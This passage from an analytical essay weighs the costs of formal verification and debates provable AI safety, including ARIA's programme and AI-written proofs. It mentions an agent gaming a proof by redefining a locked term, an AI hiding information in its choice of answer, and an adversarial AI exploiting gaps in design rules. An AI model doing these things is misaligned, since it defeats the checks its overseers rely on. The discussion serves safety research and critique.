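The effort needed to maintain the proof varied widely. One new system call took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Another change touched less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. De Millo and colleagues were therefore wrong that a proof cannot survive changes, but right that the size of a change is a poor guide to the work it requires.

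CompCert, the verified C compiler, took less work. Leroy reports 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years. The proof made up 76% of the lines and the compiler's algorithms 14%. The project later grew to 50,000 lines and 4 person-years (Leroy 2011, *Verifying a compiler*), and by 2018 to roughly 100,000 lines and 6 person-years (course slides, *Formal Verification of Compilers*).

According to microkerneldude, the ratio of proof to code is meaningless because it ignores how much the specification requires. The ratio therefore can't show that proving a compiler is about a quarter as hard, line for line, as proving a microkernel. For example, if the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order and have the right length, a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on will satisfy it. If every output number must also come from the input, a function could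 still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A full specification must also require each number to appear as often in the output as in the input. The same sorting code can meet all three specifications, but the proof gets longer each time.

Wayne's post cites Matichuk and colleagues (2015), who found that proof size grew with the square of the size of the formal statement. If that holds for a new project, a specification twice as long needs about four times as much proof. Engineers can therefore save much of that work by proving a more limited property. The post's example is proving that a sorting function always finishes and never writes outside its memory, without proving that it sorts.

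### A break-even calculation

Let C be the cost of writing a proof, M the yearly cost of maintaining it, B the loss it prevents each year, and T the number of years the code stays in use. Leaving out interest, verification pays when

`T × B > C + T × M`

Suppose a proof costs C to write and M per year to maintain. Its yearly benefit, B, is the expected yearly loss from the faults it covers, multiplied by the share of that loss it would remove. If B is smaller than M, the proof loses money every year. If B is larger, the proof pays for itself after C / (B − M) years.

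This example uses invented numbers to compare two components, a reporting tool that a few dozen employees use now and then and an encryption library installed on millions of machines. A proof for either one takes two person-years at $200,000 a year, then costs $40,000 a year to maintain.

| Invented figures, over ten years | Rarely used tool | Widely deployed library |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year without proof | $10,000 | $4,000,000 |
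| Share of loss the proof prevents | 80% | 80% |
| Total loss prevented | $80,000 | $32,000,000 |
| Cost of writing the proof | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of maintaining it | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Net return | −$720,000 | +$31,200,000 |

The library's proof pays for itself within seven weeks of completion. The tool's proof prevents $8,000 of loss a year but costs $40,000 a year to maintain, so the company should turn it down even if producing it cost nothing.

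Testing reduces the return on a proof because it prevents some of the same losses. Suppose $20,000 of extra tests would halve the tool's expected loss. The tests would save $50,000 over ten years and leave only $40,000 for a proof to save. Galois says that many potential clients have few tests or no code review, and that it is hard to tell them a proof is the best use of their money. Its work on Amazon's library came after years of audits had used up the cheaper options. Galois calls adding a proof at that stage gold plating, and notes that it restricts the market to a tiny number of critical components at rich and cautious organisations.

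The table also adds up everyone's losses, while a developer deciding whether to pay for a proof may count only its own. Kleppmann (2025) suggests in *Prediction* that this partly explains slow adoption, since users bear the cost of most bugs. If the library's developer bears 1% of the loss, the proof saves it $320,000 over ten years but costs it $800,000, so it will refuse a proof that would save the public millions. Rules that require evidence of safety before sale, as in aerospace, can change that decision. AI companies could have the same incentive to refuse, since much of the harm that AI safety researchers fear would fall on people outside the company that built the system.

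Some real libraries meet the test. *Formal Methods at Scale* (Dodds, Launchbury and Magill) describes Galois's proofs for s2n, an Amazon library that protects connections for hundreds of millions of people. Amazon's systems rerun the proofs on every code change, and the proofs often pass without repair, which keeps M low.

### Where usability enters the sum

Better usability lowers C and M because engineers spend less time learning the tool, guessing at annotations and repairing unstable proofs. If it cut both costs by 60%, the library's proof would cost $320,000 over ten years, and a developer who bears 1% of the loss would break even. The reporting tool would need a 90% cut to break even.

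Someone who blames usability and someone who blames economics could therefore agree on every number in the table but disagree about how much of the world's software is like the library, where a realistic improvement in the tools would make proof worthwhile, and how much is like the reporting tool, where it would not.

Galois accepts that the effort of learning and using the tools matters a lot, but thinks increasing their benefit may be easier than reducing that effort. One maker of high-assurance systems saw no value in greater reliability, because it believed its product was already better than its competitors' and that reliability did not win or lose sales. The company had to write millions of compliance tests by hand before it could sell anything, which delayed its releases. A formal tool that generated those tests might have been worth buying, even if the company did not care about correctness.

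Checking designs is harder to fit into this account. Wayne says it costs much less than proving code and has had spectacular successes, yet programmers still don't see the point. Wayne's separate business case for formal methods leaves out code verification because design checking is much easier to sell. If Wayne is right about the savings, engineers are turning down a good investment, and Galois is too generous in calling them rational. Wayne sells workshops on two design languages, though, and acknowledges the bias.

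Engineers may simply lack evidence about their own systems. *How to convince engineers that formal methods is cool*, from the newsletter Computer Things, separates two objections, that formal methods bring no practical benefit and that they are too hard. The only two pitches it reports as working consistently are using a formal method to find a bug in the company's current system and showing that a formal method would have caught a bug the company has already fixed. Either one gives engineers a real case in place of a guess about the benefit.

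Surveys of professionals tend to favour usability as the explanation for low adoption. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents were inclined to use formal methods if they had enough training and tool support. People who saw no benefit would be unlikely to answer that way. But training and support cost money, and their answers don't show whether an employer would find the expense worthwhile.

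Kaleeswaran and colleagues also describe a 2020 survey by Garavel and colleagues, in which 130 experts considered where formal methods might have an impact and which other methods compete with them. The topic of competing methods is closely related to whether proof costs more than it returns, though experts in formal methods may not know why other engineers choose those methods.

In their own survey of 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, Kaleeswaran and colleagues found that the engineers had difficulty with formal notation and with interpreting results. Most still thought formal verification could make a system safer, and they remained interested because it might reduce manual work. That again fits the usability explanation. But Galois's potential clients, who would have had to pay, mostly declined, and even some of the committed users in the ETH interviews brought up the balance of costs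 and benefits.

### Cheaper attacks in 2026

A company that accepts bugs in its software is partly betting that attackers will not find them, and AI has made that bet riskier. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, helped Mozilla find and fix 423 security flaws in Firefox in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. It also reports that attackers used Claude and GPT models to try to break into the water infrastructure serving Monterrey, a metropolitan area of more than five million people.

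In the invented example, suppose cheaper attacks triple the library's expected loss. The developer's 1% share of the prevented loss rises from $320,000 to $960,000, which is more than the $800,000 cost of the proof. The developer was right to refuse the proof before but would now be right to pay for it, even though the tools have not improved. If the reporting tool's expected loss also tripled, its proof would prevent $240,000 of loss and still not be worth buying.

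But AI bug-finding also gives defenders a cheaper alternative to proof. If the library's developer used it to remove two thirds of the new expected loss, the proof would again save the developer only $320,000. Galois, which sells verification, argues that defenders will lose the race to find bugs because they must find every one and an attacker needs only one. A proof that no input can make a program write outside its memory would rule out every bug of that kind, including those neither side has found. The value of such a proof depends on how many exploitable bugs remain after a search like Mozilla's. The 423 fixes show that AI can remove many bugs, and also that years of conventional testing had missed them.

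## The view that AI safety lacks properties that can be proved

An easier or cheaper proof tool helps only if an engineer can state the property to be proved. For the spending service described earlier, that property is `spent ≤ 100`, which refers only to numbers in the program. "The agent does no harm" is much harder to write down. Somebody would have to define harm, then describe mathematically how a purchase could lead to it through suppliers, customers and anyone else it affects.

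This objection responds to some very broad claims. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that people would soon be able to build powerful AI that provably meets human requirements, and that no other path guarantees control of it. One of its examples was a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order, with a proof that it cannot make certain pathogens. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) then proposed a framework made up of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) names Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantial critiques.

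### Dickson on proofs and the physical world

Dickson starts with an example of what engineers have managed to prove so far. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have stopped the software. Dickson cites estimates that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. By those estimates, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

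A proof that covered the remaining risk would need a model of the physical world, and Dickson doubts that anyone can build one for the threats that matter most. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people, for example, would require simulating the virus and a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which the researchers chose for its simplicity.

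Even a perfect model would need data about the starting state. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

Some threats also lack a specification. A genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody posts it out of context. Similarly, whether a chatbot's answer is misinformation depends on what the reader does with it as well as on its content, so a rule about content alone is not enough to identify misinformation.

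Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs but not, in the near term, with models and specifications, where most of the difficulty lies. Any AI able to solve those problems would already exist before the solution could be used to make it safe. The timing is the weakest part of the argument, since AI has advanced faster than even Dalrymple expected, but better proof search alone does not produce a model of a human body.

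Dickson's last point is that a buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to find out whether the synthesiser on the bench is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all.

### Hatfield-Dodds on moving the problem

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one part of AI safety work but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library with about a million users. It searches random inputs for one that breaks a stated property.

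The talk separates four levels: properties, specifications, implementations and reality. In the spending example, the property is that the agent stays within its limit. The specification describes the requests, the lock and the total. The implementation is the code, and the reality is money leaving an account. Each step from one level to the next can introduce an error.

Hatfield-Dodds first objects that even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the weights as real numbers might simplify the job, but computers store them as floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting before adding gives 1. The order makes no difference with real numbers, so a proof about them may not hold for the program that runs.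 Researchers can model the rounding exactly, because standards define the formats, but this makes an already enormous proof larger.

Ammann largely agrees that the weights of large models are intractable, but replies that Guaranteed Safe AI checks a model's outputs against a separate model of the world instead of trying to prove things about the weights. Hatfield-Dodds' second objection is that this approach has not solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit", because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not.

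The objection is strong for biology but weak for software, because replacing one problem with another can still be progress if the new one is easier to check. The proof for the spending service replaces a question about every possible sequence of requests with two smaller ones, whether the lock works and whether any other code writes to `spent`, and an engineer can answer both. A proof that a virus is harmless would leave the question of whether the simulated body behaves like a real one, which nobody can answer yet.

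The third objection concerns proposals to have AI write verified software instead of acting for itself. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) later proposed that powerful networks generate code with proofs and that people deploy the code in place of the networks. Hatfield-Dodds had already argued that hand-written or generated programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will keep deploying networks for those tasks. An AI used as a tool is also easy to turn into an agent. With only a few lines of code, a user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry that action out automatically.

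### Adversaries and systems designed for proof

In a comment under Ammann's reply, Omohundro answered that Hatfield-Dodds had the implication backwards. He argued that formal methods do not make safety easy, but that a complex system without a proof of safety probably has flaws, which a powerful AI will probably find and exploit. Tegmark had made a similar argument in an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*. He said that trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary, so the harm has to be impossible.

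This shows why people might need proofs, but not that they can get them. An adversary also makes any gap between the formal model and the world more dangerous. Omohundro has used the example of bridges, which stay up because engineers follow precise design rules. A proof assistant could check that a bridge designed by an AI follows the same rules. Critics replied that the rules work because the designers want the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and search for a weakness that the rules don't cover.

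Omohundro is more persuasive on designing systems around a property that people can state. Hatfield-Dodds had taken the DNA proposal as a demand to prove that a sequence is safe for humans, and said it would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro says the plan was for a biosafety board to draw up a list of allowed sequences. If the list is `L`, the machine has to satisfy a much simpler rule:

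`if the machine makes s, then s is in L`

The proof then contains no biology, because the board makes the biological judgments when it chooses the list. The board can make mistakes, and researchers who need a sequence it has not approved would have to wait. Somebody could also tamper with the machine to get round the check, so Omohundro wants a physical model of the machine and a proof that covers a stated class of attackers. That brings back part of Dickson's objection, though one machine is much easier to model than a human body.

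### Rough models that err on the safe side

Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect. But a rough model can still support a guarantee if it allows everything the real system might do, even if it also allows things the system would never do. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. A proof that nothing the model allows is dangerous then covers everything the real system could do.

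Suppose a heated tank must not go above 50°C. Its current temperature is known only to be between 20°C and 30°C, and the heater can raise it by at most 2 degrees a minute. Even if the tank starts at 30°C, it will stay within the limit for at least ten minutes. Engineers can prove this from a bound on the starting temperature, without complete data about the starting state.

A rougher model gives a weaker guarantee. If the engineers know only that the heater adds at most 10 degrees a minute, they can guarantee just two minutes. If they cannot bound the heater's effect, the model allows every temperature and they can guarantee nothing. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can find bounds for complicated systems that are both true and tight enough to be useful. In a comment under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that this is possible "risible".

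Ammann's examples do not settle whether AI safety has properties that can be proved. One is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, with three extra springs representing the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most humans, but Ammann acknowledges that it had no certified bound on its error. Another is a proposed test for viruses, which would compare each protein in a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This would avoid simulating a whole body but would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Ammann says the wider screening system built on the idea is too hard for current capabilities. The test also covers only one route to harm, and Dickson had mentioned another, in which somebody inserts a sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

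A guarantee that covers only a short time can still be useful if the system has a backup. In one design that Ammann describes, an advanced controller runs the system and a more cautious one serves as the backup. The verifier looks a few steps ahead and checks that the cautious controller could still return the system to safety. The cautious controller takes over just before that stops being possible. A runtime monitor can also compare the system's behaviour with the model's predictions and trigger the switch if they differ.

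Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitors but says they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", but monitors still make sense as engineering, because the proof holds only while the model is right and a monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. A monitor cannot help with a mistake that the sensors miss or one that causes damage before anybody can react.

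### What Ammann leaves out

Ammann also replies that a guarantee need not mean certainty. A proof can show that the chance of a dangerous event is at most 1%, for example. In the revised thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann suggests specifications that compare an AI's actions with doing nothing. One way to write this is

`P(harm if the AI acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε`

where `ε` is the extra risk people will accept. The formula is precise, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and find a trustworthy way to bound both probabilities.

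In practice, Ammann would define dangerous states for one setting at a time, such as an electrical grid or a supply chain. The approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaos does not dominate. Ammann does not think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and says it is a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do. Ammann therefore concedes much of Dickson's case, including the part about misinformation.

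Another difficulty remains with AI that can manipulate people, which Ammann says the framework should contain. One commenter asked how anybody could write a sound model of human psychology. Ammann would instead limit how much the AI can communicate. If there are `N` acceptable answers, the AI's choice among them can carry up to `log₂ N` bits of hidden information. If a proof shows that only one answer is correct, the AI can only give it or decline, which is one bit. This may work for a mathematical problem with a unique answer, but most programs and plans can be written correctly in many ways, and for those Ammann would accept a looser limit. The commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work such AI could still do if people used it only where they could verify both soundness and uniqueness.

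Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when they argue that proof is feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that proof is important. Hatfield-Dodds wanted a demonstration, and had already bet $10,000 against another researcher's $1,000 that nobody would, by the end of 2026, produce a mechanical lock with a formally verified design that cannot be picked, and build at least three copies. The terms were awkward to set because the two sides had to consider what "pick" means.

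### The narrower aim

Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers try only to prove properties of the software and hardware around an AI model:

| Objection | Proving that an AI does no harm | Proving properties of the surrounding software |
|---|---|---|
| Models differ from reality | Needs a model of physics, biology or people | Needs a model of the computer, which may omit physical leaks |
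| Nobody can measure the starting state | Engineers must find bounds on it | The program largely sets its own starting state |
| Floating-point numbers are not real numbers | Affects proofs about the network | Seldom matters, because much of this code uses whole numbers |
| Nobody can write the specification | Remains for open-ended harms | Engineers can state many properties but may miss an important one |
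| The running system may not be the one in the proof | Remains | Remains, though cryptographic checks can help |

Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but notes that users would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks the narrower aim of better software security would be excellent but is "not really an AI safety agenda". Other commenters disagreed, arguing that a hostile state could steal a carefully trained model and use it for something else, and that secure software would help people contain an AI they do not trust. Both sides have a point, since a verified sandbox can stop an AI from reaching the internet but offers no way to tell whether the advice the AI gives through the permitted channel is honest.

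Quinn Dougherty's views have moved towards this narrower aim. In 2021 Dougherty was pessimistic about formal verification as a career for people who wanted to reduce existential risk from AI. Dougherty's reasons were that nobody knew what specification a safe AI should meet, and that some threats might have no specification. A proof against an incomplete specification could also give false confidence, and a researcher who formalised a safe design could publish it but not make software companies adopt it.

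Dougherty later wrote a newsletter called *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, and in late 2025 renamed it *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*. Its stated theme is now using formal verification to help keep AI in a box. Dougherty has not concluded that anyone can specify a safe mind. In *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, Dougherty compares overall security to Swiss cheese, full of holes even if one verified part is solid, and supports hardening infrastructure such as SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. The worry about adoption also remains, and *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that venture capital for formal methods does not improve AI security by default, because someone has to apply the tools to AI security problems.

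### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to test the broader aim. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) described a gatekeeper, an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep the other AI within agreed limits. ARIA wanted a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field by the end of the programme.

ARIA made the first big change to the programme in late 2025, when it cancelled the phase meant to develop specialised AI. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models would probably acquire most of the needed skills anyway, and that the selection process would more likely than not have ended with no team chosen.

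ARIA then dropped a planned second phase of projects on physical systems. It had hoped to show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper with much less risk than through a general chat service. The plan relied partly on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA concluded events had ruled out. A gatekeeper does little to protect the public if an attacker can use a similar model without one. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple remains as a technical adviser.

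ARIA cancelled the larger test before running it, so we cannot tell from the decision whether the critics were right about modelling the physical world. The smaller first-phase projects are continuing, including one whose researchers have interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

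For now the programme concentrates on cybersecurity. In a call for proposals dated May 2026, Ammann limits the claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that send bits through wires. In principle, engineers can describe everything such an attack could do and prove that the software stays within its specification. The definition excludes attacks that exploit deceived employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels, such as a chip's power use revealing a secret. According to the call, pure cyber accounts for an estimated 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not reduce the other 60–70%.

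ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. ARIA has kept the call open, and Innovate UK Business Connect listed 31 October 2026 as the cut-off for the next batch of applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann acknowledges in the call that the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit a real attack, and the trusted base may contain assumptions that fail in use. ARIA therefore planned eight-week cycles in which teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, and an independent team then spends a week trying to break it. The attackers can read the proofs and the code beforehand. If they break in without finding an error in a proof, the builders have a week to work out what they forgot to specify or wrongly assumed, and to choose the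 next target.

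## The view that AI can do the proving

ARIA cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI partly because it expected general models to acquire most of the needed skills. About a year later, a general model wrote a machine-checked proof more than five times the size of Lean's main library of mathematics. AI like this could reduce two of the obstacles described earlier. A confusing prover matters much less to an engineer with an AI agent to operate it, and an employer who would never pay for years of expert labour might pay for a few weeks of computing.

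Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Kleppmann said that writing proofs by hand takes PhD-level training, and guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like seL4's. AI assistants were already getting good at writing proof scripts, although a specialist still had to guide them, and Kleppmann thought full automation was a few years away. Kleppmann also expected demand for proof to rise, because companies would otherwise have to pay people to review AI-generated code.

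### Why an unreliable AI can write a reliable proof

Kleppmann argues that AI models' tendency to make things up doesn't matter when they write proofs, because the proof checker will reject any invalid proof and the AI will have to try again.

Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 5% chance of being right. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 is right is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, and the checker will identify it. Retrying is much riskier when tests replace the proof checker. If the AI writes correct code 5% of the time and the tests wrongly pass a tenth of the faulty versions, the first version to pass is correct only about a third of the time. For example, the database that ran six times faster because an agent had made it stop storing data still passed its tests. An attempt to prove that the database returns the data it was given to store would have failed.

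In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, says people can trust its checker because only the kernel has to be right for a proof to count, and because users can export a proof and run it through a different checker. Two of those checkers are verified, and a third is on the way.

However, the kernel does not protect everything around the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib by fuzzing, which means running it on many generated inputs to see what breaks. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs while they run. The runtime was part of the trusted base, and the proof did not cover it.

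Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works with the proof checker Lean. The agent writes a proof and runs Lean on it. It then uses the error messages to work out what might be wrong, edits the proof and runs Lean again. After several rounds, the proof often passes.

If an agent tried to prove the repaired spending service correct by induction on `spent ≤ 100` alone, Lean would reject the proof at the payment step and show what was still unproved. The agent could then add the missing clauses about approved requests and the lock, trying again after each rejection. An agent can therefore do much of the part of the proof that takes a person the most thought by trial and error.

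Lean is so strict that people find it exhausting, but each rejection gives an agent detailed feedback. The Galois writer suggests that tools for agents should perhaps be stricter and report more about each failure, whereas tools for people are designed to avoid failures and summarize the output. Agents also benefit from better interfaces. Claude became noticeably better at proofs after the writer installed a package that let it inspect a proof's state and search the code.

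### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, less than a year after Kleppmann's prediction, Anthropic published its proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company. The project avoided the problem of writing specifications by using existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project collects fuzz tests for open-source software. Each is a small program that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to a library, for example as an image to decode. A fuzzer repeatedly runs the program on generated inputs and reports any crash.

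A fuzz test does not need to state what the right output is, because the program should never crash on any input. That makes it easy to restate as a theorem:

`for every input x under 64 MB, the program exits normally when run on x`

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (assertions are checks in the program's own code that stop it when something is wrong). A 64 MB file contains about 500 million bits, so there are roughly 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs. The theorem covers all of them, while a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction.

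*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that software automatically converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications and Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq. The proofs concern compiled machine code for RISC-V, a processor design with a relatively simple instruction set. Verifying machine code meant that nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a language made for verification, and that the compiler could not introduce a bug after the proof.

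Proofs about machine code are very long. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, and a total of about 180 million lines. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports the same total. At 600,000 lines each, 239 proofs would come to only 143 million lines, so either some proofs were much longer or the total includes other parts of the project.

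Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Proof attempts are good at finding such bugs because the theorem is false if any input crashes the program. The agent keeps getting stuck on the case it cannot rule out, and that case points to the bug.

### What the no-crash proofs leave out

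A program that exits immediately satisfies the no-crash theorem, and so does a spending service that approves every request. The property is worth having because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it is far weaker than what Klein and colleagues proved about seL4. In a few cases, Anthropic and Theorem went beyond the no-crash property. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also produced a verified interpreter for part of the Python language. That interpreter gave the same results as the usual one on 99.95% of 1.7 million randomly generated programs.

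OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) and misbehaving hardware among the risks that the proofs do not model. A proof that the program cannot crash would not have revealed the original fault in the spending service, both because the fault depended on two requests arriving together and because it did not crash anything.

The proofs also apply to a setting that few people use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the standard C library. Zellic, a security company, worked with V12 on proofs for x86, which are harder. For a routine that compares two pieces of text, the simple version that Anthropic's setup would use compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions, while the version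 chosen for Zellic and V12's x86 processor has 316 hand-optimised instructions.

Zellic and V12 started work in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof about a complete run of an ordinary x86 Linux program. The proof assumes one particular processor and a single thread. They planned from the beginning to combine AI with expert guidance. Leip explains that this effort can be most useful in modeling the processor and operating system, which experts have to do only once because every later proof can use the same model.

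Anthropic's project could spread its effort in the same way, because it needed only one model of the machine and one kind of theorem for all 239 entry points. The announcement lists fifteen authors in addition to the help from Theorem, so the project still had plenty of experts. A company that wanted to prove something specific to its product, such as a spending limit, could reuse the model but would have to write its own theorem.

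### Proofs about Signal's encryption

In November 2026 Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove properties that took much more expertise to state. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced that AlphaProof Code had verified the core cryptographic protections of the encrypted messaging service Signal, down to the machine instructions.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes proofs about a small command-line program that uses libsignal, Signal's reference implementation, to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The properties covered include confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation can become secret again after a break-in).

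For attackers without a quantum computer, the researchers used a computational analysis, which allows the attacker any feasible calculation and assumes that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. For future attackers with a quantum computer, they used a symbolic model to prove that the opening handshake stays secret. A symbolic model assumes that encrypted data can be read only with the right key, which makes proofs simpler but leaves out any weakness in the encryption itself.

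Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof at over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes, citing the project's research paper, reports about 6.5 million. Both figures can be true, but they may be counts of different things. By either count, the proof is more than a hundred times longer than the roughly 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the security specifications and the description of the ARM machine code. Those 26,000 lines are about three times as long as seL4's whole C program, and reading them takes knowledge of both cryptography and processors.

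The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. The researchers also put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program, and machine-checked proofs showed that each violated a security theorem. This is good evidence that the theorems are not vacuous, although it covers only known bugs. The proofs exclude key generation, so a fault that made Signal's keys easy to guess could expose messages without contradicting the proofs.

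DeepMind says the work took four weeks. In June, Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, had used the term "public moonshot" in its slides for a separate plan to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code. That plan, which brings together Signal, Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation, has a broader target than DeepMind's test program. Even so, a result on part of the same problem five months later is fast for a field in which seL4's correctness proof took 11 person-years.

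### What experts still do

*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* gives the most candid account of the work an expert does alongside an agent. In 2025 its writer used Claude Code to formalise a theory about concurrent programs from a paper they had co-written in 2009. They wrote almost no Lean themselves, acting instead as a "project manager" who told the agent what to do next. The project reached 2,535 lines and was about half finished when the writer described how the agent's tasks had gone:

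| Outcome | How often |
|---|---|
| The agent got a large, complex task right on the first try | Rare |
| It went in the right direction but needed more rounds with the writer | Typical |
| It got stuck on an error and kept trying much the same thing | Fairly common |
| It made a simple mistake and failed to fix it over several rounds | Fairly rare |
| It made a conceptual mistake that Lean accepted | Rare |

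The conceptual mistakes did the most damage. The agent wrote its misunderstanding into comments, later treated those comments as correct, and made further changes that depended on them. Correcting this took so long that the writer thought the project had probably been slower than doing the work by hand. Attempts also often repeated the same thing, so the calculation that assumes 60 independent attempts is too optimistic.

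Lean could not catch the conceptual mistakes because more than 60% of the code was definitions, and a definition can be wrong without making any proof fail. The writer trusted the theorems but was much less confident in the formalisation than if an expert had written it, and said that certainty would require an arduous audit.

The agents have improved a great deal since then. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 complex algorithms, most of them from graph theory. Many took between a few hours and a few days to verify. The researchers designed a ten-step process, much of which guards against the kind of trouble the Galois writer ran into.

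Claude first translates a published algorithm into pseudocode and writes a contract, which consists of preconditions and postconditions. A person reviews both, and the software then locks the contract and every definition it uses. Without the lock on definitions, an agent working on a contract that requires a sorted list could change the definition of "sorted" so that every list qualified. The proof would then be easy, and the contract would look the same. Other checks stop the agent from assuming the statements it is supposed to prove.

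Before attempting a proof, Claude tests its proposed invariants on a Python version of the algorithm. The testing software looks for states in which an invariant is false and for invariants that are true but too weak for induction. To check for weakness, it slightly changes a state from a real run so that the invariant still holds, then runs the next step. In the repaired spending service, this could produce a total of 90 with a request for 30 already approved. That state satisfies `spent ≤ 100`, but the next step raises the total to 120, so induction fails. Claude would then know, before starting the proof, that it needs a stronger invariant.

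The instability that troubled Dafny's users remains. A complete file can fail verification even after each part has passed separately, and Claude then does another round of repairs. Claude does the tedious work, but a person watches its progress and steps in when its strategy is not working. That person might suggest a proof technique or tell Claude to look for a missing fact common to several unfinished proofs. Someone who had never struggled with a verifier would find it hard to know when to give that advice.

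Production code shows a similar division of work. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of Rust in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, with 237,000 lines of Lean. Agents wrote the proofs on their own. They also helped translate the cryptographic standards and special processor instructions into Lean, but that work "still requires expert design and review".

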